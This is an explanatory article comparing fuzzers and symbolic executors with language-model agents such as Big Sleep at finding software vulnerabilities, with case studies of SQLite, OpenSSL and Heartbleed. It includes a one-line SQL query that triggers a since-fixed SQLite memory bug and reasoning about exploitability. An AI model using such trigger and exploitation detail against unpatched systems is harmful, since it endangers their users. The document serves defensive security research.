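# Fuzzing and symbolic execution as the baseline for AI vulnerability discovery

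## How fuzzers and symbolic executors find bugs, and why they serve as the baseline

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. Programmers have used automatic tools to find such mistakes for decades, and the two kinds most relevant here are fuzzers and symbolic executors. A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of altered inputs and monitors it for failures. A symbolic executor runs the program with symbols in place of input values, like the unknowns in algebra, and uses a solver to find concrete values that would send the program down a given path. Good tools of both kinds are free to download, and Google's free OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016.

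Language-model agents now search for vulnerabilities too. They read code, run tools and test their own hypotheses over many steps, and they report vulnerabilities in bulk. On November 5, 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, received an automated email from the AI company Anthropic disclosing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The email rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the service behind the email as modelled on OSS-Fuzz, with projects enrolling and Anthropic scanning their code on its own machines.

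A count of the bugs an AI system reports doesn't show whether existing free tools would have found them too. Most may be bugs that a fuzzer would have found a week later, or the system may have done something new by finding bugs that no fuzzer ever could. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the older tools work and where they get stuck.

### The fuzzing loop

The crudest fuzzer feeds a program random bytes until it crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzing adds feedback: the fuzzer observes which parts of the program each input exercises, and it keeps the inputs that exercise something new as material for further changes. Michał Zalewski made the method popular with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), released in November 2013. Its maintained successor is AFL++, and AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* sets out the procedure as a loop:

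1. Load some starting inputs into a queue. The inputs in the queue make up the corpus.
2. Take the next input from the queue.
3. Trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
4. Mutate it over and over, running the program on each altered copy.
5. If a copy produces behaviour that no earlier input produced, add it to the queue.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 depends on instrumentation, extra code that the compiler inserts at the program's branch points. A program consists of blocks, stretches of instructions that always run together, and jumps between blocks. AFL records the jumps, which it calls edges. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* explains that security bugs have more to do with unexpected transitions than with merely reaching a new block. It gives the example of one run that visits blocks A, B, C, D and E in that order, and another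 that visits A, B, D, C and E. Both runs visit the same five blocks, so recording only blocks would not distinguish them, but their edges differ: AB, BC, CD and DE in the first run, and AB, BD, DC and CE in the second.

AFL also counts how often each edge is taken and groups the counts into coarse ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It therefore treats a block running twice instead of once as new behaviour, but not a loop running 48 times instead of 47.

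AFL mutates inputs by flipping bits, adding and subtracting small integers, and overwriting bytes with values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest signed integer. It then stacks random edits and splices pairs of inputs together. It makes almost no attempt to work out what a given byte means to the program and relies almost entirely on coverage feedback. The whitepaper reports a comparison on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of changes to text files, starting from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks, compared with 855 when guided by block coverage, 1,452 when guided by edge coverage, and 1,765 when guided by edges with hit counts. The blind fuzzer produced only the first four bytes of a valid change list, while the full method produced a change list with four sections. The full method reached almost eight times as many blocks as blind fuzzing, though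 this was a single target tested by the tool's own makers.

Speed is the other ingredient. The AFL++ guide recommends more than 500 runs per second and expects most jobs to last days or weeks.

Because of step 5, the fuzzer discards an input if it has already seen all of the input's edges and hit counts, even if the input took those edges in a new order. This keeps the queue manageable, at between 1,000 and 10,000 entries for most targets. But when a bug requires an unusual combination of familiar steps, the fuzzer gets no feedback as its inputs get closer to triggering it, which is important for the comparison with AI.

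### Harnesses, dictionaries and oracles

A fuzzer produces bytes, and someone has to write a small program, called a harness or fuzz target, that passes them to the code under test. *Simple guided fuzzing for libraries using LLVM's new libFuzzer* (2015), from the LLVM Project, which develops compilers and related tools, reduced the harness to one function that receives an array of bytes and its length and passes them to a library. According to the *libFuzzer* manual, a good harness must tolerate any input, including an empty or enormous one, and must never exit. It should also run fast and behave the same way each time on the same input. Narrow harnesses usually work better than broad ones, so a library that reads several file formats should have one for each.

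This work takes skill, and mistakes are easy to overlook because a fuzzer with a broken harness keeps running and reports nothing. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, a 2026 progress page from a bug-finding project, describes a 25-year-old bug in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web. An old cipher routine could read past the end of a buffer, and the project found the bug when it repaired a broken harness.

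Good starting inputs help too. For a graphics library, the libFuzzer manual suggests a variety of small image files. A dictionary, a list of keywords and special byte sequences, spares the fuzzer from discovering `SELECT` one letter at a time. With a dictionary and the usual feedback, AFL can reconstruct much of the grammar of SQL or JavaScript. When the input is itself a program, though, the parser rejects the result of most random edits. In *FUZZILLI*, Groß, Koch and colleagues avoid this by mutating programs in their own intermediate language and translating the result into JavaScript, so that the edits remain meaningful.

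A bug-finding tool also needs a bug oracle, which is whatever decides that a run went wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash, but crashes are an unreliable sign of memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not. A famous example is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014 and let attackers read pieces of a server's memory. Boeck (2015) explains in *How Heartbleed could've been found* that a program that reads beyond a buffer will usually just receive whatever bytes are there and carry on.

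Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to turn silent errors into visible crashes. AddressSanitizer surrounds each buffer with forbidden memory and stops the program as soon as it touches that memory. Boeck reports that it slows programs by a factor of about 1.8, compared with roughly 20 for the older tool Valgrind. The difference is decisive for fuzzing, which needs millions of runs. Other sanitizers catch arithmetic overflow and the use of uninitialized memory. By default, libFuzzer also reports a failure when a single input takes more than 1,200 seconds or uses more than 2,048 megabytes of memory.

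All of these miss logic bugs, in which software breaks one of its own rules without crashing, unless someone writes a check for the rule. Fuzzers do catch some, such as a carry propagation error in OpenSSL's arithmetic, cited by Google (2017), that made results incorrect without violating memory safety.

OSS-Fuzz combined these parts and ran them at scale. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (December 1, 2016) describes libFuzzer and AddressSanitizer running on a large distributed system that processed about 4 trillion test cases a week. The trial had already found 150 bugs. One fuzzer found an overflow in FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices, a few hours after a programmer introduced it, and it was fixed within the day. The latest official count, on the project page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, is that the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and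 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025.

That record is the main reason to use fuzzing as a baseline. When an AI system reports a bug in a project that OSS-Fuzz covers, fuzzers have often been testing that project for years, but whether they ever tested the function in question depends on the harnesses.

### Symbolic execution

Take an invented program that reads two 32-bit unsigned numbers from its input, a tag and a position:

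```c
char buf[64];

void parse(uint32_t tag, uint32_t pos) {
    if (tag == 0x5A17C0DE) {
        if (pos < 80) {
            buf[pos] = 0;
        }
    }
}
```

The buffer holds positions 0 to 63. The programmer meant to write 64 in the second test but wrote 80, so positions 64 to 79 fall outside the buffer, and the program overwrites whatever lies next to it.

A symbolic executor calls `parse` with two unknowns, T for the tag and P for the position. At the first `if` it has no value to compare, so it follows both branches and notes for each what must be true of the unknowns. These notes are the path conditions. The program has three paths:

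| Path | Path condition |
|---|---|
| Wrong tag | T ≠ 0x5A17C0DE |
| Right tag, position rejected | T = 0x5A17C0DE and P ≥ 80 |
| Right tag, write goes ahead | T = 0x5A17C0DE and P < 80 |

On the path where the write goes ahead, the executor asks one thing more: can the write land outside the buffer? It adds P ≥ 64 to the path condition and hands the whole to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas:

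T = 0x5A17C0DE, P < 80, P ≥ 64

The solver might return T = 0x5A17C0DE and P = 64. Those two numbers, written as eight bytes, are an input that triggers the bug. A tester can run the ordinary program on that input with AddressSanitizer on and watch the program fail.

Had the programmer written 64 correctly, the formulas would have contradicted each other and the solver would have reported that no solution exists. That result amounts to a proof that this write is safe for every possible input. A fuzzer can never provide such a proof, because however many runs finish without a crash, the next one might still crash. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) states that exhaustive symbolic execution is, in theory, sound and complete for any decidable analysis, but is unlikely to scale beyond small applications.

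### One comparison, two methods

The two methods differ most on the tag check. The solver gets the required tag directly from the equation, whereas a uniformly random 32-bit guess passes with probability 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At 500 runs per second, a fuzzer guessing that way would need 99 days on average to get past the first line. Triggering the bug also requires the position to be one of 16 values out of 2³², so two random numbers would trigger it with probability 1 in 2⁶⁰.

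Makers of fuzzers know this problem well and have narrowed the gap. One remedy is to have the compiler rewrite the four-byte comparison as four nested comparisons of one byte each. Now a guess that gets only the first byte right opens a new edge. The fuzzer saves that input, mutates it further, and sooner or later gets the second byte. Each byte takes about 256 guesses, so the expected total is

4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, in place of 256⁴ ≈ 4.3 billion.

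A real fuzzer must also change the right byte in the file. If it changes one random byte at a time in a 100-byte input, the expected total rises to about 100,000 runs, which still takes under four minutes at 500 runs per second. The libFuzzer manual includes a similar toy program, which checks the first three characters of its input one by one and crashes if they are "HI!". In the sample log, coverage rises at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 before the crash.

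libFuzzer has another remedy as well. It intercepts comparison instructions while the program runs and uses the two values under comparison to guide its mutations. In an optional mode it counts the bits in which the two values differ and treats a count it has not seen before as new coverage, so that a guess with 9 wrong bits ranks as progress over one with 10. The manual warns that this can halve the speed and make the corpus several times larger.

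Checksums are harder to get past. A PNG image stores one for each of its sections, and the correct value depends on all the other bytes in the section, so any mutation to the data makes the checksum wrong. The libFuzzer manual recommends compiling a special version of the program without such checks. A solver can often compute the right value for a simple checksum, but not for a cryptographic hash, which is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the input.

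### Path explosion, and ways around it

If solvers are so strong, why did fuzzing become the standard? The answer lies in the number of paths. Suppose a program contains *n* `if` statements in a row, each testing a different part of the input. Every one can go either way regardless of the others, so the program has

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ paths.

Ten branches give 1,024 paths. Thirty give about a billion, which would take an executor 12 days at 1,000 paths per second. A program with 50 branches is still small, but at the same speed it would take more than 35,000 years. This growth in the number of paths is called path explosion.

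Loops increase the number of paths further. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in KLEE, the best-known free symbolic executor. Each further iteration of a loop adds new conditions on the unknowns, so KLEE must treat it as a separate path even though the code is the same. A loop that runs 100 times with one undecided branch in its body yields 2¹⁰⁰ paths.

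A coverage-guided fuzzer avoids this problem because it tracks branch outcomes, not paths. The program with 50 branches has 2⁵⁰ paths but only 100 branch outcomes, and two well-chosen inputs could cover all 100. But if a bug fires only when 30 of the branches go a particular way together, the fuzzer will have recorded each of those outcomes early on, and nothing in its records distinguishes an input that satisfies 29 of them from one that satisfies none. The solver can handle this combination like any other list of conditions, provided that the executor picks that path from the billions available.

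*Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) calls constraint solving the primary bottleneck of symbolic execution. Real programs also read files, call the operating system and follow pointers whose targets depend on the input, and someone must decide how to represent these operations in formulas.

Concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic", reduces the solver's work. The tool runs the program on an actual input and records the path conditions along the way. It then reverses one of the conditions and solves for an input that takes the other branch. On the invented program, it might start with tag 0 and position 0. That run records T ≠ 0x5A17C0DE. The tool reverses this condition, obtains an input with the right tag, and runs the program on it. The new run records P < 80, and reversing that condition gives an input with position 80, and so on. Each run follows a path known to be possible,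 so the solver can skip many feasibility checks. Where a value is too complicated to express as a formula, the tool can use the actual number from the run.

Two systems from 2008 showed that these ideas could find bugs in software people use. Cristian Cadar, Daniel Dunbar and Dawson Engler built KLEE and tried it on GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. The tests it generated covered more than 90 percent of the lines in the average program. Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs, including three in Coreutils that had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. At Microsoft, Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar built SAGE, a concolic tool for programs that read files. According to *Coyote C++* (2023), KLEE can treat memory addresses as unknowns, while SAGE uses the actual addresses from the run.

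SAGE's developers report that it found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, after static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and simpler fuzzers, so the bugs it found were usually ones those tools had missed. This order makes SAGE's added value easier to judge than in most later comparisons, but nobody can tell how many of those bugs the simpler fuzzers would have found with another month.

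Hybrid designs use each method where it is strongest. The fuzzer runs until it stops reaching new code. A concolic executor then takes inputs from the fuzzer's corpus, solves for an input that satisfies the comparison blocking the fuzzer, and adds it to the corpus for the fuzzer to mutate.

Outside research, such systems remained the exception. AFL's documentation dismissed symbolic and concolic execution as "extremely promising in experimental settings" but slow and unreliable in practice. Symbolic execution also needs harnesses, which are harder to write than those for fuzzing. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) identifies writing them as the main obstacle to using the method on large codebases, because a person must choose where to start, decide which values to leave unknown, and write stand-ins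 for the rest of the program. The three engines that OSS-Fuzz supports for its searches, libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, are all fuzzers. The record of what automatic testing has found in open-source software is therefore mostly a record of fuzzing, and it provides little evidence of what symbolic execution would have found with the same machines and labour.

### Reach, trigger, detect

An automatic tool finds a bug only if its input *reaches* the faulty code and *triggers* the fault, putting the program into a state where that code misbehaves. Something must then *detect* the failure. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark for fuzzers, introduced these terms as separate measures of a fuzzer's performance.

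In the invented program, an input with the right tag and position 10 reaches the faulty line without doing harm, while the same tag with position 70 triggers the fault. Without a sanitizer, the fault may still go undetected, because the stray zero can land in a neighbouring variable and let the program finish as usual.

Magma's users can measure the first two conditions because its makers know where the bugs are. They took real bugs from public reports, put them back into current versions of the programs, and added a small probe next to each. The probe records when execution reaches that spot and when the values there satisfy the condition for the fault. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran AFL++, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer for 24 hours each on a version with nine programs and 127 bugs. Together the fuzzers reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43. No input reached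 the other 50, and 34 were reached but never triggered because no input produced the right values. AFL++ alone triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10, so the baseline depends considerably on the choice of fuzzer.

These runs lasted only a day, while OSS-Fuzz has been running for years, so the shares do not apply to heavily tested projects. They do show, contrary to a common assumption, that fuzzers can cover a line without testing it for bugs. Google made the same point in November 2024 after finding a new vulnerability in cJSON, a small library for reading data files, in a function that already had its own human-written harness. Line coverage does not record the different settings and program states that can make the same lines behave differently.

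A fuzzer can fail to reach a bug simply because the buggy code isn't in the build. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues examined a buffer overflow in the linker of GNU Binutils, a set of tools for building programs. OSS-Fuzz tests Binutils but has no record of the overflow, because one line in its build script switches the linker off. This miss differs from the 34 in Magma, where fuzzers could have found the bugs but didn't, and from a logic bug that fuzzers trigger daily without an oracle to detect it.

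### The counterfactual baseline

To determine what an AI system added, we have to compare its results with a counterfactual baseline. The baseline is what would have been found without the system, by whom, and with what resources. Nobody can observe this, so people usually rely instead on the fact that no one had reported the bug before.

Even if no coverage-guided fuzzer has found a bug, one may still be able to, as Heartbleed shows. The bug entered OpenSSL in March 2012 and stayed there for two years. No coverage-guided fuzzer had found it until April 2015, when Boeck took the last vulnerable version and wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL talk to each other. He let AFL mutate the first message of their exchange and used AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. The bug appeared after about six hours. Two days later the LLVM Project reported that libFuzzer found it in less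 than a minute.

Boeck's test is a rediscovery experiment, which runs one method afterwards to see whether it finds a bug that another had found first. Such experiments err in the opposite direction, by overstating what the method can find. In *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, Zalewski (2015) was sceptical of the result even though it favoured his own tool. He wrote that a person who already knows the bug can hardly avoid tuning the set-up towards it. He proposed asking whether anyone would have thought to run the tool in this way, on this code, before the bug was known, and if so, why nobody had done it.

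Boeck conceded part of the point, though he had tried not to use special knowledge of the bug. AFL existed when Heartbleed became public, but few people had heard of it, and the early versions were awkward to combine with AddressSanitizer. When he ran the same set-up on the newest OpenSSL code, it found nothing. However, one of the two original discoveries of Heartbleed did come from fuzzing, by the security company Codenomicon, which used an older fuzzer written specially for the protocol.

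The answer therefore depends on whether we judge the older tools as people had set them up or as they could have been set up. Fuzzers missed Heartbleed for two years, but with one extra harness they would have caught it in an afternoon, once the software was mature enough. The two standards can also give very different figures for bugs that AI systems find today. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer and a language-model agent that both search Chrome's JavaScript engine for bugs. The overlap was 25 percent among vulnerabilities the two had reported over six months, but roughly 60 percent in experiments designed to test what each could find, on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Each tool could find many of the bugs it had missed in practice.

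The baseline should also account for how long a fuzzer takes to find a bug. If a fuzzer would have found a bug three years later, relying on it would have left users exposed in the meantime. Later bugs also tend to take more machine time to find than early ones.

The measured value of an AI scan also depends on what it is compared with. Stenberg remarks that if curl had not signed up for Anthropic's scans, somebody else would probably have found and reported the same 45 flaws, since many people now have capable models and the tooling to run them. The scan may therefore have added little beyond convenience compared with a world that lacks only Anthropic's service. The same reports could be worth much more if the alternative were fuzzers and no language models. How much more depends on how many of the flaws a fuzzer would have reached, triggered and detected.

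## Big Sleep and the SQLite bug of 2024

In November 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, announced that an AI agent named Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory-safety bug in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. The team then ran a fuzzer on SQLite to see whether it would also find the bug. This was the first widely reported case of an AI team testing its own find against a fuzzer.

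The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown bug of this kind in widely used software. As ITPro noted, Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found different kinds of vulnerability.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Big Sleep began as Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) described in *Project Naptime* and had been developing at Project Zero since mid-2023. They hoped that language models would eventually find "unfuzzable" vulnerabilities. Naptime gave a model four tools that imitate a human researcher's working environment:

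- a code browser, which displays any function and lists the places that use it
- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building precise inputs
- a debugger, which runs the target program with AddressSanitizer and can pause it to inspect values
- a reporter, with which the model declares success or gives up

When the model declared success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed, so Naptime relied on the same bug oracle as a fuzzer. A crashing input proves that a bug exists, which Glazunov and Brand consider a significant reason why fuzzing caught on far more widely than static analysis. They had the model make many independent attempts because it was inefficient at exploring several hypotheses in a single attempt.

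Glazunov and Brand tried Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that includes small artificial programs with planted bugs. On the tests for advanced memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but the tools account for only part of the gain. With Meta's original prompt, adding AddressSanitizer and allowing 20 tries raised the score to 0.42. After Glazunov and Brand removed an accidental shortcut from the programs, the model scored 0.32 with 20 tries without Naptime and 0.55 with it. They concluded that models could do "rather basic" vulnerability research but were still far from changing a security researcher's daily work.

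Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. For its first extensive test on real software, the team chose variant analysis, the search for bugs similar to one already fixed. Attackers kept exploiting such variants, which Google Project Zero took as a sign that fuzzing was not catching them. A known bug also gives a model a definite starting point. The team picked SQLite because a competitor in a DARPA contest had found a less serious bug there earlier that year.

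The team started with recent commits, the recorded changes to SQLite's code, and discarded trivial and documentation-only ones. For each remaining commit, it gave the agent the programmer's message and the changed lines, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current code. The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### A row identifier treated as a column number

The bug was in `generate_series`, an extension that produces a list of whole numbers that queries can treat as a table. Its visible column is `value`, and three hidden columns, `start`, `stop` and `step`, hold the settings. While SQLite plans a query, a function called `seriesBestIndex` checks which of the query's conditions restrict these columns and records the results in an array with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6.

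SQLite refers to columns by number, and `value` is number 0. Every row also has an identifier, the rowid. Since this is not an ordinary column, SQLite marks a condition on it with the special value −1. The function handles `value` separately. For everything else, it subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in the array:

| Condition on | Column number | Position in the array |
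|---|---|---|
| `start` | 1 | 0 |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 |
| `step` | 3 | 2 |
| rowid | −1 | −2 |

Each position takes up four bytes, so position −2 lies eight bytes below the start of the array. Developers' builds catch the negative position with an assertion, a check that stops the program if one of the programmer's assumptions is false. Release builds leave the assertion out, so the program writes below the array. With some compilers and settings, this overwrites half of a pointer that the function uses on its next pass through the loop. The team therefore thought an attacker could probably exploit the bug.

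The bug report, which Vulners' *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow Vulnerability* (2024) reproduces, triggers the fault with one line:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1, 1) WHERE rowid = 1
```

The bug posed little practical danger. By default, SQLite's command-line shell includes the extension, but the library that other programs embed does not. SQLite's developers fixed the bug in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the bug appeared in an official release.

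The bug was also recent. In the earlier release 3.46.1, preserved in Debian's copy of *series.c*, the function skips every column number below 1, so −1 does no harm. A comment in SQLite's later version of the file describes an update of August 22, 2024, that made the function use conditions on `value` as well. To do this, the new code picks out column number 0, and it no longer skips −1. The bug report concerns a build of October 5, so the bug had probably existed for about six weeks. Although SQLite had been fuzzed for years, fuzzers had had only those six weeks to find this mistake.

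### The agent's path to the crash

The agent started from a commit that made a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, which are tables that code computes on demand, like `generate_series`. It first hypothesized that the planner might mishandle some of the conditions in a `WHERE` clause, and it began by reading the planner functions that the commit had changed.

To test the idea, the agent adapted a test case that came with the commit. The test failed before it reached the code in question because it needed the `tcl` extension, which this build lacked. The agent used the error message, as a fuzzer can't, to work out that it needed a different virtual table, and searched the source code for built-in ones. It found several, chose `generate_series` and wrote a query for it, still with only a vague idea of the bug it was trying to trigger.

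The program crashed in `seriesBestIndex`, outside the functions the agent had been examining. The agent had reproduced a slightly different bug from the one it first suspected, only loosely related to the commit. Google Project Zero notes that this often happens to human researchers too. The agent's reasoning became much more precise once it had a failed assertion to explain. It traced the failure to the value −1, wrote a query aimed at the rowid, and produced a summary almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

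In other runs the model used `generate_series` without first looking up which virtual tables existed. The researchers said the agent seemed to know far more about SQLite than they did. Presumably the model learned this from the large amount of public code and writing about SQLite, in which case the result may not carry over to obscure or private software. Google did not publish how many runs failed or how much computing the search took, so the agent's efficiency cannot be compared with a fuzzer's.

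### Why fuzzers had missed it

*How SQLite Is Tested* reports that SQLite has 590 times as much test code as program code and that its tests take every branch of the core in both directions. But the branch figure excludes extensions such as `generate_series`.

Google Project Zero found that the fuzzers had missed the bug mainly because of their setup. OSS-Fuzz's harness for SQLite does not include `generate_series`, so its fuzzers could not reach the faulty line. Another harness included an older version of the function that did not have the bug. SQLite's public AFL materials include a configuration for fuzzing the command-line shell, the same program the team gave Big Sleep, but hardly anyone seems to use that configuration.

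So far, this comparison is weak evidence about the two methods, because Big Sleep had a build that contained the bug and the fuzzers did not. To make the test fairer, the researchers followed SQLite's instructions for AFL, chose the command-line shell as the target, and checked that the starting inputs contained both `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. They then tried to help it, for example by adding the necessary keywords to its dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to the crashing one, because coverage was a poor guide.

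Coverage was a poor guide to this bug because every ordinary call to `generate_series` already runs the faulty lines. SQLite turns the call's arguments into conditions on the hidden columns, so `generate_series(0,100,5)` means the same as asking for a start of 0, a stop of 100 and a step of 5. The faulty lines process these conditions harmlessly, with positions 0, 1 and 2. A condition that sets the rowid equal to some number takes the same branches as one that does this for `stop`. The only new edge leads to the failed assertion, and an input that takes it has already crashed the program. AFL therefore almost certainly ran the faulty lines, but its feedback could not guide it any closer to triggering the bug. It should have detected the bug once triggered, since the instructions in SQLite's AFL repository switch assertions on.

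### How much the AFL run shows

The researchers used their knowledge of the bug to help the fuzzer, but it still failed to find the bug. That help makes the failure more convincing, although hindsight makes a successful rediscovery, as with Heartbleed, hard to trust.

However, the 150 CPU-hour run was short. SQLite's developers run their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, continuously on about 16 cores, so it reaches 150 CPU-hours in less than ten hours. Over the bug's six weeks, it would have run for about 17,000 CPU-hours. It did not report the bug either, but it is unclear from Google's account whether its build included the extension.

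AFL was also the wrong tool, as the team admitted, because most of its edits break SQL's grammar. SQLite's developers made AFL a standard part of their testing in 2015 and dropped it in 2019 in favour of better fuzzers. Their fuzzer dbsqlfuzz is designed around the structure of its inputs and changes the SQL and the database file together. After they introduced it, bug reports from outside fuzzers almost stopped.

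AFL had once done very well on SQLite despite the grammar problem. In *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way* (2015), Zalewski reported 22 crashing inputs from about 30 minutes of his own work. He spent five minutes extracting a dictionary of SQL keywords and later started the fuzzer from around 550 short files taken from SQLite's own tests. Google's team compared this with its own run, in which AFL missed the bug, and suggested that AFL had reached a natural saturation point after years of fuzzing. The lack of useful feedback explains the miss better. AFL may well have reached saturation on SQLite's old bugs, but this one was only six weeks old.

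A fuzzer that knew some SQL might not have needed the feedback. Suppose that it builds valid queries from a list of 20 virtual tables, five column names for each (counting the rowid) and six comparison operators. The numbers are invented, but they allow only

20 × 5 × 6 = 600 combinations,

and one of these is `generate_series` with the rowid and an equals sign. At 400 queries per second, the speed of one copy of dbsqlfuzz, the fuzzer would hit on it in a second or two on average. Somebody would first have to put `generate_series` on the list, though, and include it in the build.

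The team did not report trying a symbolic executor. One that ran `seriesBestIndex` by itself, with the column number as an unknown, should find the negative position easily, since the formula is a single subtraction. But someone would first have had to choose that function out of all of SQLite and then rule out column numbers that SQLite never passes to it.

The run therefore supports only the conclusion that this bug was hard to find for a fuzzer that mutates text blindly, even on the right target. Google Project Zero claimed no more than that. It described its results as highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer written for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agents of 2024 at finding vulnerabilities. By 2026, Groß reports, Big Sleep was finding more vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine than the fuzzer Fuzzilli.

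### The SQLite flaw of July 2025

On July 15, 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The flaw was in official releases, and Google said that attackers already knew about it and were about to use it. The company believed this was the first time an AI agent had been used to directly foil such an attempt.

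This search, unlike the one in 2024, began with traces of attackers preparing to exploit an unknown flaw. Google told The Hacker News that its threat intelligence staff had found the traces but could not immediately identify the flaw. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code, which suggests that the staff had already narrowed the search. The catalogue entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

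In the 2025 case, the people running the agent already knew that a serious flaw existed and had some clues to it. In 2024, the agent started from an ordinary commit, and nobody knew whether there was anything to find. The 2025 case is therefore weaker evidence of what Big Sleep can discover unaided, even though the flaw mattered more.

Coopersmith (2025) relays Google's technical explanation in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list. The flaw concerns aggregate queries, which compute values such as totals and averages. SQLite numbers the columns these queries refer to, and it cut each number from 32 bits to 16. A signed 16-bit number can't exceed 32,767, so with more columns than that the number became negative, and SQLite later used it as an array index. Google rated the flaw as high severity. SQLite's developers point out that an attacker must first be able to run arbitrary SQL,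 which few applications allow.

Google published no fuzzing experiment for this flaw, but AFL would probably have struggled to find it. A query that names 32,768 different columns, at five characters each, is over 160,000 characters long, while AFL keeps its inputs short. AFL also groups loop counts into ranges, the highest of which starts at 128, so once a query had made the numbering loop run 128 times, adding columns would produce no new feedback from that loop. A fuzzer designed to test SQLite's size limits might do better.

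The next month Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in popular open-source software, mostly in programs such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*. Google withheld the details until the projects had fixed the flaws, so outsiders could not yet repeat the SQLite experiment on any of them.

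## Language models that write fuzzing harnesses or steer symbolic execution

Fuzzers missed the 2024 SQLite bug mainly because their usual harness left out the extension that contained it. A language model can write a missing harness, which an ordinary fuzzer can then use to search for bugs. Models can also help symbolic executors by writing harnesses for them or choosing which parts of a program to explore first. In these designs, the model helps the older tool reach more code, but the older tool still finds the bug.

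### OSS-Fuzz-Gen

In August 2023, Google announced that it was using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. SecurityWeek reports that in one early trial, generated harnesses raised code coverage of tinyxml2, a small XML parser, from 38 to 69 percent without human help. Google's engineers estimated that a person would need at least a day to match this, and several years to do the same for every OSS-Fuzz project. One generated harness also rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a known OpenSSL vulnerability, in code that fuzzing had not previously covered.

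Google divides the work into five steps:

1. Draft a harness.
2. Fix any compilation errors.
3. Run the harness and fix obvious mistakes that make it fail.
4. Run it for longer and triage the crashes, which means working out the cause of each.
5. Fix the vulnerabilities.

In 2023 the model handled only the first two. It worked from a simple prompt with a few fixed examples and retried using the compiler's error messages. Google released the framework, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as open source in January 2024. By then its harnesses were adding coverage in 160 projects, but for many others the model could not produce any working harness.

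Two changes helped. Google indexed the OSS-Fuzz projects so that each prompt could include the relevant function and type definitions, the places that use them, and existing tests. This left the model with fewer details to make up. Google also had the model do steps 3 and 4, so that it could use the results of running a harness to revise it, as a programmer would. People still did step 5.

By November 2024 the generated harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. Fuzzers using these harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities, and Google later raised the count to 30 on the framework's page. According to SC Media, the model in all 26 cases was code-bison, an early Google coding model far weaker than today's.

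Google stressed that these projects had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. But when a project's fuzzer reaches only 77 lines of code, those hours are weak evidence that the project has been well tested.

### A bug in OpenSSL and a bug in cJSON

The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. It concerns elliptic curves over binary fields, which some cryptographic systems use. The elements of such a field are polynomials whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. After each multiplication, the software divides by a fixed field polynomial and keeps the remainder, much as a clock keeps the remainder after dividing by 12. The field polynomial must not have smaller factors. For example, x⁴ + x + 1 is acceptable, but if we drop the constant term we get

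x⁴ + x = x(x³ + 1),

which is not. Any longer polynomial without a constant term fails in the same way, because x divides it. OpenSSL (2024) explains that if a program passes such an invalid polynomial to certain low-level functions, the library may read or write outside the bounds of an array.

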